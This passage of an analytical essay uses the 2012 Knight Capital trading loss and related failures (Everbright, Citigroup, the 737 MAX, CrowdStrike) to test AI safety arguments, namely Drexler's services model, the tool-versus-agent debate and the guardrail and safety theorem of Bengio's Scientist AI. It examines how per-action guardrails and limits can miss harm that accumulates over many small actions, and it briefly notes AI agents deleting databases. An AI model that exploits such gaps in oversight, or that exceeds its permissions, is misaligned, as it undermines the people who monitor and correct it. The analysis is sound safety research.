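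Drexler partly allows for this. He suggests that developers can price computing above its market rate to shape a system. They could treat unused functions the same way, for instance by requiring someone to justify each one every year or delete it.

Engineers can also check a bound directly by assuming that the main safeguard has failed. Knight's engineers could have connected the software actually installed on each server to a simulated exchange, sent it a small order with each flag set in turn, and counted the shares it bought. On the eighth server, this test would have produced an endless stream of orders. On the other seven, which would have passed, they could then have disabled the counter and looked for whatever stopped the orders next. They would probably have found that SMARS had no other limit on quantity.

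### Whether services are easier to make safe

In one respect, the Knight case supports the claim that services are easier to make safe than agents. A simple check would have stopped Power Peg, but a capable agent might have found a way around such a check.

Knight did not use the easy controls, although it had the money and the engineers to build them and the law already required some of them. Drexler's claim that good practice in AI development tends to align with safety describes what developers have reason to do. Knight had every reason to avoid losing $460 million, but it still left the router without a limit. A system that seems simple and has worked for years may even receive less attention than one that people fear.

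One of Drexler's more specific reasons for optimism is that services consist of modules, separate parts with separate functions. Developers can test each part by itself, monitor what passes between parts, and reuse well-functioning parts in systems with other purposes. According to Shah, if services exchange information through clearly defined channels, people can understand what the whole system is doing even when they can't see inside the services.

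Knight's system had separate parts, which provided places to put checks, including an obvious one between SMARS and the market. But Knight also broke Power Peg by reusing a part, when engineers moved the counter so that another application could use it. Other parts may depend on a part that works well staying where it is. Knight's system also failed to pass information between its parts, since SMARS never received the information that the parent orders were complete.

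The flag shows that a clearly defined channel can still be misleading. An engineer monitoring it would have seen a correct message arrive at all eight servers. To find the fault, the engineer would also have needed to know which version of the code each server was using to read it. Modules make a system easier to understand only if people keep track of how they depend on each other.

Drexler also argues that small failures contribute to safety, because large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and AI systems misread handwritten digits before they misread road scenes for self-driving cars. Developers should therefore know a good deal about how a technology fails by the time it can fail badly. He expects them to study, avoid or tolerate unexpected failures, but not to ignore them.

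As Drexler would predict, Knight had a smaller failure first, in October 2011, about a sixtieth the size of the later loss. Its lesson for the router wasn't obvious enough, and Knight fixed only the system that had failed.

The comparison with aircraft is also weak because a small aircraft can kill only the few people in or near it, while the harm from Power Peg depended on how long it ran. The fault would have been a nuisance if someone had stopped it after a minute, but it ran for 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. When software acts quickly, a small first failure can become a very large one before anyone learns from it.

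Drexler also points out that many copies of a system can share their experience. If a thousand self-driving cars use the same software and one of them meets a new problem, the developer can correct all of them. He calculates that if developers promptly correct the cause of a new error, any particular copy has at most a 1 in N chance of encountering it, where N is the number of copies. Knight had eight copies of its router. Seven were working, and comparing them with the eighth might well have revealed the cause. Instead, the staff drew the wrong conclusion from the one bad server and spread the fault to the rest, so all eight failed. Sharing a correction across every copy is a great advantage only when the correction is right.

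Ngo's main objection to the services model is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. By "powerful" he seems to mean intelligent or capable. The router was a simple program whose power came from its access to a great deal of money. That kind of power makes a service dangerous but doesn't make the limits it needs more complicated. A $2 million limit is as easy to write for a company with billions of dollars as for one with ten million.

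Ngo nevertheless accepts that superintelligent services would be significantly less likely than a superintelligent agent to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Services could still cause more accidents overall. If a service were one-tenth as likely as an agent to have a serious accident in a given year, but companies ran 50 services for every agent, the services would have five times as many serious accidents. These numbers are invented, but a higher total is plausible if people use services more freely because they consider them safe.

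### Speed and the "tool AI" debate

The last of these safeguards is human decision-making. Drexler expects it to give way in some tactical decisions, which people make quickly and often. In missile guidance and financial trading, a system that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't, so he expects companies and armies to let AI act directly. He expects people to stay in charge of strategic decisions, which have more at stake. People have more time to make these, and an AI system that could make an excellent decision could equally well suggest excellent options for them to choose from.

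By this division, SMARS made tactical decisions. No single child order mattered much, and no sensible firm would ask a manager to approve each one. But taking positions worth several times the company's equity is a strategic decision, and nobody at Knight made it. The router accumulated those positions through millions of tactical decisions. Leaving strategy to people protects a company only if something prevents the small decisions from adding up to a large one.

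An older debate was about whether AI should act at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". A LessWrong user reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool calculates which action would best achieve an aim and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it.

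The router sent its orders without showing them to anyone first, so it was not a tool in this sense. Power Peg wasn't an agent in this sense either, because it never calculated which action would be best. It belonged to a large class of software that acts on fixed rules without asking permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave examples in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and high-frequency trading programs execute stock orders in microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overestimate how much software works like Google Maps because the software they notice is the kind that talks to them.

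A tool version of the SMARS router would have shown each child order to an employee for approval. If one employee had approved every order without thinking, taking two seconds each time, they would have approved 1,350 orders in 45 minutes, or about 135,000 shares. At the actual loss of $1.15 a share, Knight would have lost about $155,000. Even this inattentive approval would have prevented more than 99.9 percent of the loss, because it would have slowed the router down.

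Requiring a person to approve each order would also have made the router too slow to be useful. Knight would have needed about 3,000 people to approve orders at the speed Power Peg traded. Normal business was slower, but customers who expect a trade within a fraction of a second would still have gone elsewhere. The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* using Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a whole process becomes when one step speeds up. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. A firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the program gets faster.

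Gwern uses Knight as an example and finds the loss "not too surprising", because a high-frequency trading firm can't stay profitable with many people in its decision loops. When something goes wrong, people may therefore struggle to understand the problem and intervene before the losses grow. This explains why nobody at Knight reviewed each order, but not why the router had no automatic limit. Such a limit could have worked about as fast as the router itself, so competition didn't require Knight to go without one.

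Karnofsky had anticipated that some people would choose agents to gain power quickly. He replied that conventional wisdom already considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before its makers are very sure it will do its job helpfully. The Knight case suggests that conventional wisdom is a weak protection. The firm had let its router act for years, and its managers probably did feel sure of it because it had been working well. But they had no good reason to be sure about the code that ran on 1 August.

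Even a true tool can do harm if people follow its advice automatically. Gwern points out that the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze affect traffic because so many drivers follow their suggestions, and that sending each driver along the individually fastest route can slow everyone down. People who rely on a tool for long enough may also lose the skill to check it. Gwern concludes that "toolness is no guarantee of safety". Ngo expects a similar change at the top of companies, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out. AI systems would then make strategic decisions as well as tactical ones, contrary to what Drexler expects.

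A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged that both sides had been "fairly wrong". The commenter said AI systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected, but were "extremely non-agentic". AI agents now write code and delete databases, so "extremely non-agentic" no longer describes them. Yudkowsky and Gwern expected companies to let software act without review, and they have been right about trading for a long time.

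### Who claims safety by construction

A system is safe by construction if its design makes it safe without anyone monitoring it in use. The Knight loss would be strong evidence against anyone who claimed that narrow systems that act in the world are safe by construction. Readers can easily attribute this claim to people who did not make it.

Karnofsky wrote that an AGI running as a tool could be "far more safe" than one running as an agent, which does not guarantee safety. Drexler comes closer to a guarantee when he calls language translation an example of a safe service, even at a superintelligent level. He means that it avoids the classic dangers of AI agents. A bad translation also does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it, an advantage that Knight's router lacked. For services in general, Drexler recommends testing before release, monitoring afterwards and repeated upgrades,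 which suggests that he does not consider them safe by construction.

Bengio's "safe by design" comes closest to a real claim of this kind. Both it and LawZero's mathematical argument apply to an AI that takes no actions, so the failure of SMARS doesn't contradict either of them. The failure would become relevant if a company connected such an AI to something that acts. For example, if a trading firm let a router buy and sell automatically on share-price forecasts from an honest, goal-free AI, the router could still buy the same shares 19,000 times even if every forecast were sound.

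## Whether a proof of safety would have covered this failure

Strictly, "safe by construction" means that someone has proved a system safe. Engineers do use formal verification to prove that programs have certain properties. Bernardi and colleagues include the Knight loss in their case for this practice, and Passmore (2017), in slides on applying it to trading software, lists the loss among the failures that justify the effort. Whether a proof would have helped Knight depends on which program it covered and what it established about that program.

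### The property the router broke

For every parent order, a router should obey this formula at all times:

shares filled + shares in open child orders ≤ shares ordered

An open child order is one the router has sent that could still trade. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router has bought 700, and two child orders for 100 shares each are waiting at an exchange. The left side is 900, so the router may send only one more order for 100 shares.

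The formula has to include open orders because exchanges take time to report trades. A router that counted only executed shares could send an order for the last 100 shares, then send another before the report of the first trade arrived. According to the SEC, Power Peg's counter tracked only executed shares, so Power Peg may have had this weakness even before 2005, unless the code waited for a reply to each order before sending the next.

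Engineers usually prove such a formula by induction. It holds at the start, when the left side is zero, so they only have to show that no later event can make it false.

| Event | Filled | Open | Left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sends a child order for 100 shares | no change | +100 | +100 |
| 60 of those shares trade | +60 | −60 | no change |
| The exchange cancels the other 40 | no change | −40 | −40 |

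Only sending an order can push the left side above the limit. If the router checks the sum before sending each order, the formula holds after any number of orders in any sequence.

The same proof fails for Power Peg after 2005, because its outdated count let it send an order when the customer already had all 1,000 shares. Trying to prove the formula would have exposed the bug at that step.

Trying to prove a program safe can also expose smaller mistakes. A loop that sends 100 shares whenever its count is below the target works for an order of 1,000 shares, but it buys 1,100 for a customer who wants 1,050. Someone who tested only multiples of 100 would miss this.

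### What formal verification could have found

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a given property. An engineer writes the property in a formal language and proves it, often with a tool such as Lean that checks every step. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software for medical devices such as artificial organs, points out that a test tries only some inputs, while a proof covers everything its specification allows. For the router, that would mean every order size, every sequence of replies, and both settings of the flag.

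*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a blog account, reports that Knight deleted its failing tests of Power Peg in 2005. If so, the other tests could still have passed while Power Peg was broken. But a proof about the whole router has to cover all the code that an order can call, so nobody could have completed one until the engineers repaired Power Peg, deleted it, or wrote down an assumption that no order would ever carry its flag. The plan to reuse the flag in 2012 would have contradicted that assumption.

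*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a real payment workflow. It uses model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a system for one that breaks a rule. The search found seven gaps, all in the code for handling failures. In most of them, the software gave up on a transfer that might still go through and did not keep the record it needed to recover. In real runs, the unmodified software recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. As with Power Peg, the software acted on a record that no longer matched what had happened.

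Verification would have been expensive for Knight in 2012, but AI has since made it cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents do most of the proof work. Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the agents. People still have to check that the theorem is the right one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for another kind of software, warns that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing".

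A pupil in Petricek's imagined classroom objects that proofs only move the difficulty from writing the program to writing the specification. That difficulty is serious for a large business system, but the share-count formula is one line long, so it is far easier to review than a router.

The formula also does not require the router to buy the right stock or pay a sensible price, and a router that never sends an order satisfies it. If Knight's trading programs had kept sending SMARS new parent orders, as *The Knight Capital Disaster* claims, every parent order could have satisfied the formula while the total grew without limit. An automatic limit on Knight's capital would still have stopped the trading.

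### The old code on the eighth server

Even if Knight had correctly proved in July 2012 that its new code obeyed the formula, it would still have lost the money. The server that the technician missed was running the old code, which the proof would not have covered.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for analyzing who or what controls high-risk automated actions, lists among its limits that the analyzed model may not match the installed software. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) is close to the router's case because it uses induction to prove that a system of AI agents conserves a shared budget. It states that a deployment "does not inherit the theorem" if the model omits a real event, such as an automatic retry outside the system's gateway.

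A proof also depends on the tools used to build and run the program. The cryptography project's proof assumes that the compiler, which turns the program into instructions for the processor, works correctly. Bernardi and colleagues show that nearly identical code calculates 30 factorial (30 × 29 × 28 and so on) correctly in one programming language but wrongly in another, whose ordinary integers are too small to hold the answer. A proof could miss this kind of error if it assumed that a share counter can hold a number of any size.

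A proof about all eight servers would have needed the assumption that each was running the verified code, which Knight could have checked automatically. Each server could have calculated a fingerprint of its software, a short value that changes when the software does, and refused orders if the fingerprint didn't match that of the verified code. This check would have stopped the eighth server before the first flagged order arrived. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* recommends this general kind of monitoring for assumptions that engineers cannot settle in advance.

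The check would have had to continue during the event. Even if all eight servers had started the day with verified code, the staff would have replaced it with Power Peg when they removed the new software. Another of Petricek's pupils, who strongly favors proofs, admits that if people change a system while it is running, proofs would have to cover their interactions with it, not only a fixed program.

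Knight could also have modeled the installation. It copied the new code over several days, so it knew that old and new versions would run at the same time. A model with one old server and one flagged order would have been enough to find the fault.

### A check at the router's exit

Knight could instead have enforced the formula with a separate program, or gate, at the point where orders left SMARS. The SEC suggested roughly this control. If Knight had proved the gate correct, the formula would have held for the eighth server's orders too, even without a proof about Power Peg.

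*Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) similarly presents a formally verified program for matching buyers with sellers on stock exchanges, and uses it to build fast checkers that can monitor existing exchanges for errors.

The gate would rely on several things outside its own code. Every order would have to pass through it, so no server could have a separate connection to an exchange. It would have to get each parent order's size from the system that sent the order to SMARS, since a faulty router might report the wrong size. It would also have to keep its totals through a restart. If they reset to zero, the gate would let the router buy another 1,000 shares for a customer who already had them, which is much the same mistake as Power Peg's.

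Someone would also have to install the gate. If it were part of the SMARS software, a technician who missed a server would leave that server without the gate. The gate would be safer on a separate machine that every order had to pass through. If it were missing there, no orders would get through and people would notice quickly.

The gate must also apply the right rule. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate for AI trading agents that would release a trade only after Lean had proved that it met the firm's rules. Rashie cites Knight and claims that with this gate erroneous orders "cannot physically reach the market". But one of the example rules is that no trade may exceed 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. Power Peg's trades were worth about $1,700 each. Under that rule alone, Lean would have correctly proved that each trade complied until Knight had less than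 $17,000 of available capital left.

Adding the share-count formula would fix this, and the check would probably be fast enough. Rashie cites tests in which checking an access request against a Lean model took 5 microseconds on average, while Power Peg made a trade about every 670 microseconds.

### The Scientist AI argument

A trained neural network is harder to verify than a router because it has no short specification that engineers can compare with its code. Yoshua Bengio's group therefore tries to prove mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

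Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data separate facts from claims. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can go in as a fact, but a statement by the Flat Earth Society goes in only as the fact that the society made it. The predictor is supposed to explain what people say, including what they say about their goals, without learning to imitate them. Training rewards it for matching the probabilities that the data support, and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so it has no direct incentive to steer events.

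A guardrail then screens each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. The same method could screen actions proposed by an AI agent.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its use would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set amount overall. Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

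probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R describes how common dangerous predictors are before training. It is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

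The proof takes only a few lines, because C × R limits the dangerous share in every group and therefore overall. Showing that C and R are small is the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

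They expect C to be small because no training signal favors dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that a predictor would not cause by chance, since these take many coordinated errors or very large ones. In their example, harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

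### One fault and four million trades

If one error is enough to cause the harm, the same arithmetic gives one in 100. Power Peg made about 4 million trades, nearly all of them unwanted, by repeating one fault rather than making millions of independent errors. A chatbot guardrail could similarly misjudge one kind of reply and approve it in thousands of conversations without any hidden plan. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that their argument for a small R weakens if the harmful errors follow patterns common among predictors with similar loss.

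The theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, harm from people who misuse the predictor, or agents built on top of it. It leaves open whether the training data contain enough information for even a perfect predictor to recognize a danger.

Knight's loss is closest to the honest mistakes, although it was caused by a disabled counter, not a lack of data. It shows how serious the excluded accidents can be. When a system can act quickly with a lot of money, one wrong branch in a program can do great harm, even without coordinated errors.

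A defender of Scientist AI can fairly reply that this does not count against the theorem, which is meant to rule out misalignment, in which an AI system steers events toward outcomes its developers did not intend. The theorem concerns a predictor behind a guardrail, and nobody is proposing to connect the predictor to a stock exchange without one. If a company did use the predictor for trading, the guardrail would be there to screen the orders. The company's protection against accidents would then depend on the guardrail, not on the theorem.

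### Whether the guardrail would have seen the fault

If such a guardrail were placed at SMARS's exit to prevent a loss of more than $100 million, it would evaluate each child order separately, and an order for 100 shares looks harmless. The predictor keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to supply a history of earlier queries but do not require it. Without that history, the guardrail could not distinguish the first 100-share order for a customer's 1,000 shares from the eleventh, which would exceed the customer's request.

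Even with the history, the guardrail might approve the order. It compares releasing one order with withholding it, while keeping the rule for all other orders the same. If the others are going out, Knight will lose more than $100 million with or without this one. If the guardrail is blocking the others, this one will lose about $115, the actual average per order. In both cases a single order makes almost no difference to the risk of a huge loss, so an accurate guardrail could let all of them through.

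Bengio and colleagues recognize that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large effect, so they need a further assumption about the total risk. They suggest that a system could keep a running risk budget. They measure risk as the logarithm of the odds. Suppose Power Peg's 4 million trades raised the probability of a huge loss from one in a million to 99 percent. On this scale, the increase is about 18.4, or less than 0.000005 per trade if spread evenly. A threshold of 0.01 for each order would not have stopped any of them. A total budget of 0.1 would have run out after about 22,000 trades, or 15 seconds, by which time Knight would have lost around $2.5 million.

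These numbers are invented, and the budget works only if the small increases add up to the total. Comparing one order at a time does not guarantee that they do, and Bengio and colleagues leave that for the designers of a particular system to establish.

The designers could instead define the harm as any child order that breaks the share-count formula. Given the order history, and assuming that later orders would also be blocked, an accurate guardrail would calculate that the eleventh order makes this harm almost certain and would withhold it. But a simple gate could check the formula without a neural network and with less risk of error. This harm also requires only one wrong approval, so it isn't one of the coordinated harms for which R is supposed to be small.

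A guardrail would be more useful for problems that nobody had written a formula for. A predictor with data on what customers had ordered and what Knight was buying could reasonably rate leaving the router connected for another minute as very dangerous, even without any information about Power Peg. But it would need accurate and current data, and on 1 August Knight's own position reports were late and wrong.

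The guardrail's design also depends on doing nothing being the safe choice. Blocking Power Peg's extra orders would have been safe, but once Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, it had to trade again to get rid of them. A guardrail that blocked those trades would have left the firm exposed to further losses. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

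## Whether other narrow systems fail this way, and whether limits help

Knight's loss shows that a system with one small task can nearly destroy a company, but not how often that happens, because people would not study the case if the update had gone well.

### A failure rate from a single failure

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to get a probability out of the case anyway. They split the expected loss from an automated system into three parts:

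expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

The formula is sound as long as harm comes only from failures. It usefully separates spending on testing, which lowers the first number, from spending on limits and kill switches, which lowers the second.

For Knight, they set the expected loss at $440 million, the chance that a failure causes harm at 0.9, and the size of the harm at $500 million, their estimate of the firm's maximum exposure. The chance of a failure is then 440 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or 0.98. They conclude that each new software release at Knight had a 98 percent chance of failing.

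The first of those figures is wrong. An expected loss is an average over all releases, including those where nothing went wrong, but Knight lost $440 million in its worst release. If a family lost a $500,000 house in a fire and treated that as the expected loss, the same method would wrongly imply that houses nearly always burn down.

The result is also implausible, because it implies that Knight had only about a one in 100,000 chance of making even three updates in a row without a failure. The result depends heavily on the assumed maximum exposure of $500 million. If Knight's equity of $1.46 billion is used instead, the chance of a failure falls to 33 percent. With the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah give as the actual harm, it rises to 111 percent, which is impossible.

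Estimating how often updates cause such losses requires the number of releases. Suppose 100 brokers had each released 1,000 updates, and one update had caused a loss like Knight's. The rate would be 1 in 100,000. Counting only Knight's updates would give 1 in 1,000, which is far too high, since Knight is counted only because it failed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

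The error doesn't undermine the paper's advice on oversight. Srivastava and Sah calculate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 percent, by lowering the chance that a failure causes harm from 0.9 to 0.15. That percentage is the same whatever the failure rate, although the 0.15 is an assumption. Their advice on testing is undermined, because they imagine testing reducing the failure rate from 98 percent to 10 percent. If the true rate was anywhere near 1 in 1,000, a rate of 10 percent would be roughly 100 times higher.

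The failure rate also affects whether improved oversight is worth its cost, which they put at $1 million to $5 million a year. If a firm makes 50 releases a year and 1 in 1,000 fails, the oversight saves about $19 million a year on average. If 1 in 10,000 fails, it saves less than $2 million, which might not justify the cost, though a firm might still pay to avoid bankruptcy.

Collections of incidents do not supply the missing failure rate. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. Many involve single-purpose systems, and Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. That is a good reason to take narrow systems seriously. But the database relies on journalists, so it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases, and it does not count the systems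 that worked. Its cases are more useful for learning how narrow systems fail and what stops them.

### Four cases beyond Knight

| Case | Fault | Speed | Limits in place | Harm | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everbright Securities, August 2013 | An untested function bought whole baskets of shares | 26,082 orders in two seconds | An 80 million yuan limit that did not work | 7.27 billion yuan of unwanted shares | Everbright and investors misled by the price rise |
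| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | A control function relied on one faulty sensor | The first crash came 13 minutes after takeoff | No limit on repeated commands | 346 deaths | Passengers and crew |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | A trader typed an amount in the wrong field | $1.4 billion of sales in 14 minutes | Several blocks, but none on the total order | A $48 million loss and a brief fall in European share prices | Citigroup and investors who sold at low prices |
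| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security update crashed Windows computers | 78 minutes until the company withdrew it | A faulty automatic check and no staged release | About 8.5 million crashed computers | Mostly customers |

Everbright, one of China's largest brokers, is the closest match to Knight. One of its desks traded on small price gaps between a fund and the shares it held. In *光大乌龙指:人错还是程序错?* ("Everbright's fat finger: human error or program error?"), Ouyang Liangyi, a finance scholar at Peking University, writes that a trader wanted to reissue orders for 24 stocks and asked a programmer how to use the "redo" function. The programmer pressed the button to demonstrate, but the program called the wrong function and tried to buy 24 complete baskets of shares, each worth about 1 billion yuan.

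Beijing Review (2013) quotes a different account, which Everbright's president gave two days after the event. The president said the system did not get the usual feedback after placing an order, so it kept repeating the order. This would make the fault even more like Power Peg's. But WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* reports that the Chinese securities regulator blamed "program call errors and quota control failure", and that explanation fits Ouyang's version better. Ouyang adds that Everbright had never tested the redo function and had been using the system for less than a month.

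Before trading began, an employee had entered the desk's limit for the day, 80 million yuan. Everbright admitted in its own report, which Zhang Qiang reproduces in a teaching case for Northwest Normal University, that the software did not properly check the available funds for this type of order. The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, about 290 times the limit. Unlike Knight's $2 million limit, this one was supposed to block orders, but it failed. Sending an oversized order to a simulated exchange would probably have revealed the problem.

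Everbright's trader noticed and cancelled the remaining orders within about two minutes, more than 20 times faster than Knight did, but by then the desk had bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, or about $1.15 billion. No employee could have stopped the orders from going out, because the software sent them all in two seconds.

The exchange did not stop the orders either. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16* explains that each order complied with its rules on price and size. As at Knight, the total was unacceptable even though the individual orders looked acceptable. The exchange checked sales in advance because it had records of who owned which shares, but it left checks on purchases to the brokers and banks that could see the buyers' money.

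The main share index rose almost 6 percent within three minutes, and some investors took the rise for good news. Ouyang estimates that small investors who bought near the top lost more than 4 percent. Everbright spent the afternoon selling funds and index futures to protect itself, and it began before telling the public that its own mistake had caused the rise. It reported a loss of 194 million yuan, but Ouyang calculates that, because of these sales, it might have been more than 50 million yuan ahead at that day's closing prices. According to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013), the regulator confiscated 87.2 million yuan of profit from the sales. With the fine, the penalty came to 523 million yuan, well over twice the reported loss. Unlike Knight, whose shareholders bore most of the cost of its error, Everbright had shifted some of the cost to people who did not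 know what had happened.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a file of rules for detecting attacks. By CrowdStrike's account, one rule looked for 21 pieces of information, but the installed software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. An automatic check should have rejected the file, but it had a bug too. Withdrawing the file did not repair the crashed computers, and technicians had to fix many by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

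A staged release would have worked much better at CrowdStrike than at Knight, because the faulty file crashed computers almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the computers that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines and had a clear reason to stop. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files.

The "flash crash" of May 2010 often appears on lists with Knight, but it was a different kind of event. US regulators traced it to a fund manager's program selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program was following its instructions, and the crash came from the way many traders' systems reacted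 to each other. Limiting a router to a share of the trading in a stock has a similar weakness, because the limit rises when other computers trade more. A simpler limit, an automatic five-second pause in trading on the futures exchange, helped to end the fall, and prices began to recover.

### How much Citigroup's blocks stopped

The Citigroup case began with a typing error, not a software fault, but it is useful here because two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, worked out how much of the mistaken order each block stopped.

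On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value and its number of units, and the trader typed the value into the units field. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system created an order for 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
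| The system created an order for | $444 billion |
| Blocks in the order system stopped | $248 billion |
| Blocks in the trading system stopped before trading | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic blocks stopped about 94 percent of the order. Most of the rest, roughly $25 billion, was still unsold when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to act. Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as it had intended.

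The percentage of an order that limits block can therefore make them look more effective than they are. Blocking 94 percent of an order that is thousands of times too large still leaves one that is hundreds of times too large. Limits are better judged by how much harm they can let through.

Citigroup's main limit of this kind was $2 billion per stock. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so a typical order passed. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Citigroup later lowered the limit to $250 million. The orders the trader had intended averaged about $166,000, so even the new limit allows an order in a single stock to be about 1,500 times too large.

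A limit on the whole basket would have stopped the entire order. The trader would have had to correct the typing error, and the bank would have lost nothing. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since May 2013, but the London desk had none.

The warnings that people could override were much less effective. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 for blocks that the trader could not override and 646 that the trader could dismiss. It showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the rest without scrolling down. Another box then displayed the remaining total of $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

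Live monitoring did not help either. The team responsible had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time and did not test the path of an order through all of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority thinks tests of the full path could have revealed the gaps between controls.

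### Limiting repetition on the 737 MAX

The flight-control function MCAS had an even narrower job than Knight's router. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes it as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

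On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor that MCAS relied on was wrong by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The reading therefore still looked abnormal when the nose was at a normal angle. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

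The FAA (2020) identified three safety issues with MCAS itself: it used a single sensor, could repeat its command after resetting, and had too much authority over the tail. The repetition is the closest parallel with Power Peg. When the pilots used their electric switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again. Its actions did not correct the faulty sensor reading that triggered it, just as Power Peg's orders did not update the count that kept it running.

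Pilots could turn the function off, but that safeguard was unreliable. A different crew had the same problem on the same plane the day before. According to AVweb, they switched off the automatic tail adjustment and landed at their destination, but did not report the fault in a way that reached the next crew. The next crew did not know what was wrong, so people died even though the off switch worked. An Indonesian investigation found that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to such a malfunction (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

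Boeing's repair limits MCAS without relying on pilots to diagnose the fault. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and the pilots' switches no longer reset that limit, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. MCAS also ignores the sensors if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, so an error of 21 degrees in one of them would turn it off. If both sensors had the same error, the comparison would not detect it, but the limit on repetition would still apply.

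Boeing also capped MCAS's total authority. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* emphasizes how little Boeing had to change in MCAS to make a false activation harmless. The original version was dangerous because its designers had not limited what it could do when it received bad information.

Turning MCAS off is safe because, as Leeham News points out, the plane can fly without it. A function a plane needs to stay in the air would require a backup instead. Stopping a router is more like turning off MCAS, because the delayed orders cost customers something, but rarely much.

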